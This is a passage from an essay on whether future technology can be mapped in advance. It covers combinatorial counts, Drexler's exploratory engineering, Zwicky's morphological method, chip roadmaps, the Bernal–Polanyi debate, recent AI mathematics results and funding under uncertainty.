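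1 / (1 − f + f/s),

which here is about 1.25. Nielsen expects robots to collect data much faster than people do, and new bottlenecks to appear once the old ones have gone. Robots could run a hundred trials side by side, but finding out whether patients keep weight off for two years takes two years.

Popper's limit on self-prediction is a further obstacle, and it matters more as the planner takes over more of the world's research. An AI system that had replaced human scientists would have to predict its own discoveries to forecast technology.

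### Counting the combinations

Even among known technologies there may be too many combinations to examine. The historical tech tree held over 1,550 technologies when its author described it in Asterisk. That number gives

1,550 × 1,549 / 2 = 1,200,475 pairs

and

1,550 × 1,549 × 1,548 / 6 = 619,445,100 triples.

If a person spends one minute on each combination and works 2,000 hours a year, the pairs take ten years and the triples about 5,200. A government could afford to hire 5,200 people to finish the triples in a year, and AI systems could presumably do it faster. The sets of four, of which there are about 240 billion, would take two million working years.

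Judging the combinations is harder than listing them. Suppose 1,000 of the triples would make important inventions, and a reviewer recognises all of those but also wrongly approves one in every 1,000 of the rest. The reviewer's list will contain about 620,000 triples, of which only one in 620 would make an important invention. At $1 million per test, testing them all would cost $620 billion, or $620 million per important invention. Another transistor would be worth far more than that, but few funders would accept 619 failures for each success.

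These figures also understate the problem, because the same parts can fit together in many ways and most of the parts for distant inventions don't exist yet. Each new technology adds 1,550 possible pairs and 1.2 million possible triples.

### Three kinds of map

How much these obstacles matter depends on what the map is supposed to show.

- A possibility map shows what people could build under known physical laws, whether or not anyone yet has the tools.
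- A next-step map shows the adjacent possible, one step from what exists now.
- A route map shows the whole sequence of steps to a distant technology, with dates.

Planners have tried to draw all three, with very different success.

### What known physics allows

The engineer Eric Drexler calls his method of drawing a possibility map exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him comparing it to the conceptual stage of ordinary design. Its purpose, however, is to find a lower bound on what a future technology could do, not to build anything. Drexler gives the example of rockets in the early twentieth century, when people understood the physics of propulsion well but lacked the metalworking and engineering skill to build large vehicles.

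Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the central equation in 1903. A rocket's gain in speed is

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁),

where v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at launch and m₁ its mass when the fuel runs out. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as it does when its fuel is gone. That is hard to build but not absurd, and dropping empty stages on the way makes it easier. Someone could do this calculation half a century before the first satellite.

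*My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler's description of the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". He applied the method to machines that would build products with atomic precision, most thoroughly in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). The US National Academies reviewed such proposals in 2006 and accepted that people could do the calculations, but thought that nobody could reliably predict the machines' eventual speed, error rates or efficiency.

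This criticism is fair if the reader wants a forecast, but Drexler claimed less than that, at least for the method. The Oxford Martin School's announcement of his lecture, *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), promises answers to a "limited yet illuminating range of questions". A lower bound can be correct even if nobody ever builds the machine, and the best design may look nothing like the one in the calculation. The method is weakest where the known laws are incomplete, as they were for nuclear power in 1890.

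### What is one step away

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed a method for mapping the next steps on a single problem. Zwicky (1948), in *Halley lecture*, described this "morphological method" as no more than an orderly way of looking at things. He had applied it to jet engines during the war, when it became clear that not even the richest nation could afford to experiment at random. He expected its users to trespass on many fields and anger their specialists. In *The March Into Inner Space*, Zwicky complained that people had entered the air age without any realistic vision of what was coming.

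The user lists the main features of a device and every option for each, then considers all the combinations. The National Academies' *Propulsion Taxonomy* does this for aircraft engines, using five features: ten energy cycles, two modes of operation (continuous or intermittent), three ways to raise the pressure, five ways to release energy from the fuel and eight kinds of propulsion. These give 2,400 combinations.

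Most of them disappear quickly. Eight of the ten cycles cannot run continuously, so the first two features give 12 power plants instead of 20. The three ways to raise the pressure turn these into 36. Only two of the five energy sources are powerful enough for ordinary aircraft, which makes 72, of which 60 are intermittent and 12 continuous. An intermittent plant can drive two kinds of propulsion and a continuous one seven, so the total is

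60 × 2 + 12 × 7 = 204.

The committee thought that only a very few of the 204 deserved more than passing attention.

Such a table can turn up an option that specialists have overlooked. TIME's *Underwater Jet* (1949) describes how Zwicky approached the problem of running a jet engine under water, where there is no air to burn fuel in. His answer was a fuel that burns in water. However, the table's author can only enter things they already know about, so the method can help find new combinations of known things but not a new phenomenon.

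Computers have made much larger tables practical. *There are billions of ways to build an engine* (RTX, 2025) describes how engineers at RTX's Pratt & Whitney designed a hydrogen-burning aircraft engine. Its roughly 70 components could fit together in about 10⁷⁵ ways. A program called DISCOVER applied rules about which components work together and found 4,202 feasible arrangements. Without it, the team would probably have explored about five.

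The search helped with a design that an engineer can't find by changing one part at a time, because the parts depend on each other. The team wanted to recover water from the exhaust and inject it into the engine as steam. A smaller engine core makes the water easier to capture, and the water makes a smaller core feasible. DISCOVER helped the engineers see that they needed both. But they had thought of steam injection themselves, and one of the program's developers said DISCOVER does not supply "ideas that we couldn't have written down".

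This is a company's account of its own software, and RTX expects hydrogen aircraft to be decades away. Still, it shows that a planner with good rules for eliminating combinations can cope with a huge number of them. Engineers have such rules for engines because they have studied the components for decades, but nobody has comparable rules for combining any two of 1,550 technologies.

### A route with dates

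The semiconductor industry probably came closest to mapping its technology in advance. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. From the early 1990s until 2016, engineers from competing companies published joint roadmaps that looked about fifteen years ahead. The roadmaps listed how small the parts of a chip would have to become and what materials and machines this would take. The engineers coloured a requirement red if nobody yet knew how to meet it in manufacturing.

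The roadmaps were partly self-fulfilling. A toolmaker who expects every customer to want equipment for finer chips in six years will start to develop it now, and the chips arrive on time partly because of the forecast. This makes the industry's record weaker evidence of foresight, but it may be the best reason to publish a roadmap. The National Academies call a forecast successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it.

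The engineers also made large mistakes inside their own field. In the 2001 edition, they predicted that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010. Clock speeds levelled off below about 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated, and manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. The roadmap also covered only one programme, chipmaking, so nobody could have learned from it that chips for video games would revive neural networks.

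A longer route is even less reliable. If each step depends on the one before and has an 80% chance of working as expected, a ten-step route has only an 11% chance of working as planned. A planner can redraw the map after each surprise, as the chip engineers did every few years, but then nobody has the full route in advance.

### Bernal against Polanyi

British scientists had argued since the 1930s about whether to plan research at all. The physicist John Desmond Bernal made the best-known case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought unplanned science wasted effort and neglected human needs, and he admired the organised research of the Soviet Union. He did not believe anyone could schedule discoveries, so he wanted plans that scientists could change as results came in. *The Spectator* (1941) took up the cause after a conference of scientists. It wanted them to organise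 the departments of science so that each had free access to all the others, which would have directly addressed the problem of insiders' limited view of other fields.

Polanyi thought it was impossible to map technology in advance. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that several helpers have to finish quickly. If they divide up the pieces and work apart, few will fit together. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond as soon as someone else adds a piece. If a single director controlled their work, the team could do no more than the director could alone.

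Polanyi's argument rests on how much one mind can take in, so it gets weaker as the planner gets more capable. A planner can also copy the arrangement he recommends by letting thousands of AI agents see one another's results and choose their own next steps. The puzzle analogy makes both central planning and independent coordination look somewhat more effective than they would be in research, because anyone can test a puzzle piece in a second at no cost.

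Polanyi's second argument drew on his appearance with the philosopher Bertrand Russell on the BBC's *Brains Trust* in January 1945. Someone asked them about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. Within months the first atomic bomb had exploded, and *Time* magazine put E = mc² on its cover. Polanyi argued that if two well-informed people could not see the application forty years after the theory appeared, Einstein could not have had it in mind when he began.

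He was right about Einstein, but the story is poor evidence about planners. The scientists in charge of the American bomb project knew the answer in January 1945, and knew roughly when the bomb would be ready, but Polanyi and Russell did not because the project was secret. Relativity was also only a small part of what the builders needed. Einstein's equation implies that the Hiroshima bomb turned about 0.7 grams of matter into energy, but it does not show which nuclei will split, and chemists found that out by experiment.

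Polanyi also described one attempt at planning. In 1945 the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. After a year the Society recommended seven new schools of research. The chemists had asked for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of chemistry, ever mentioned this to him. He treated the episode as proof that no central authority can effectively improve on scientists' own choices, but one failed committee cannot prove that.

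Michael Polanyi wrote in "The Republic of Science" that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." But he explicitly set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories, so his claim doesn't cover Bell Labs or most of the inventions that a map of technology would have to show.

Polanyi's own policy does not require anyone to map future technology. He wanted universities to appoint the most distinguished scientists whatever their subject, and funders to move money from exhausted fields to growing ones. The weakness of this policy is that it relies on scientific opinion to decide who is distinguished. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, but accepted this as necessary to keep out cranks. Reviewers judge plausibility by what their field already believes, so work orthogonal to those beliefs is the most likely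 to be suppressed.

### What AI systems have found so far

Mathematics is a good test of what a widely read AI system can discover, because it requires no experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a resolution of a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

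OpenAI could try thousands of problems without forecasting which were ready to be solved, because an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. A planner needs forecasts much more when each attempt takes years, as Frank Whittle's first jet engine did. Attempts that take less time or computing reduce this need, but they don't make anyone better at forecasting.

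The model also worked on questions that people had already asked. A passage quoted in NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* compares such systems to someone who finds a needle after another person has built the barn and pointed out where to look. People still decide which questions are worth asking. This limits the evidence, because a planner who waits for others to pose the questions will miss advances that begin with a new one.

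Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system on human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that asking the right questions separates great scientists from good ones.

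Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models would fail. A model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks it could not make the jump to the assumptions themselves. There was too little data in 1911 to infer them from patterns, and they did not follow from accepted premises. The October results are proofs, so they fit the claim about deduction. Whether models can make the jump has to be tested by experiment, and Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* describes researchers who are testing models trained only on historical texts.

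The date makes Hassabis's test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and by 1911 he had calculated that the sun should bend starlight. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry he would need. A system that passed would show that reasoning from existing knowledge can produce a radically new theory, which would be strong evidence against premise 3. Passing would not show that the system could have predicted X-rays from what was known in 1894, because discovering them required an observation.

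According to NewsNowGR, Elon Musk has objected that Einstein's achievement is far beyond ordinary human intelligence. For planning, a more serious problem is that the examiners already know the answer. Physicists proposed several other theories of gravity between 1911 and 1915, and a planner would have had to know which one to support. A more useful test would ask the same system to list the advances it expected by 1940, with a probability for each, and then measure the list's precision and recall.

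### Planning without a map

A funder who cannot map technology in advance can pay for several routes to the same goal. *Technology Forecasting* points out that the atomic bomb and Moon landing projects both did this. The bomb project built plants for three different ways of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. The two largest enrichment plants cost about $500 million each, out of a total of roughly $2 billion. That expense was acceptable in wartime because it allowed work to proceed without anyone knowing which method was best.

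Spreading the money is not always the better choice. Suppose a funder's favourite method has a 50% chance of success with the whole budget and 30% with a fifth of it. The other four fifths could go to four long shots, independent of one another, with a 10% chance each. The chance that at least one of the five works is then

1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁴ = 54%,

slightly better than backing the favourite alone. If the long shots have only a 5% chance each, the figure falls to 43%, and the funder should have backed the favourite. So even a policy of variety depends on a forecast, although a rough estimate of the odds is much easier to make than a map.

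When attempts are cheap enough to repeat, the funder can learn the odds along the way. *Timing Technology* recommends Thompson sampling, which chooses each option as often as that option is likely to be the best. This gradually moves the funder towards what works without completely giving up on the rest. Suppose method A has worked in three of ten attempts and method B has failed in its only one. If the funder began by treating every success rate as equally likely, B has a 46% chance of being better, so it should get the next attempt 46% of the time. Once B has failed ten times in a row, its share drops to about 5%.

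Backing a variety of projects is also politically risky. If a funder backs ten independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will fail, and the programme may lose its funding before anyone can tell whether the policy was sound.

*Timing Technology* also advises funders to revisit old failures when circumstances change, which can cost very little. Engineers at Langley redid the calculation Edgar Buckingham had used to argue against the jet engine only after sixteen years, but anyone with his report could have redone it each time aircraft became much faster.
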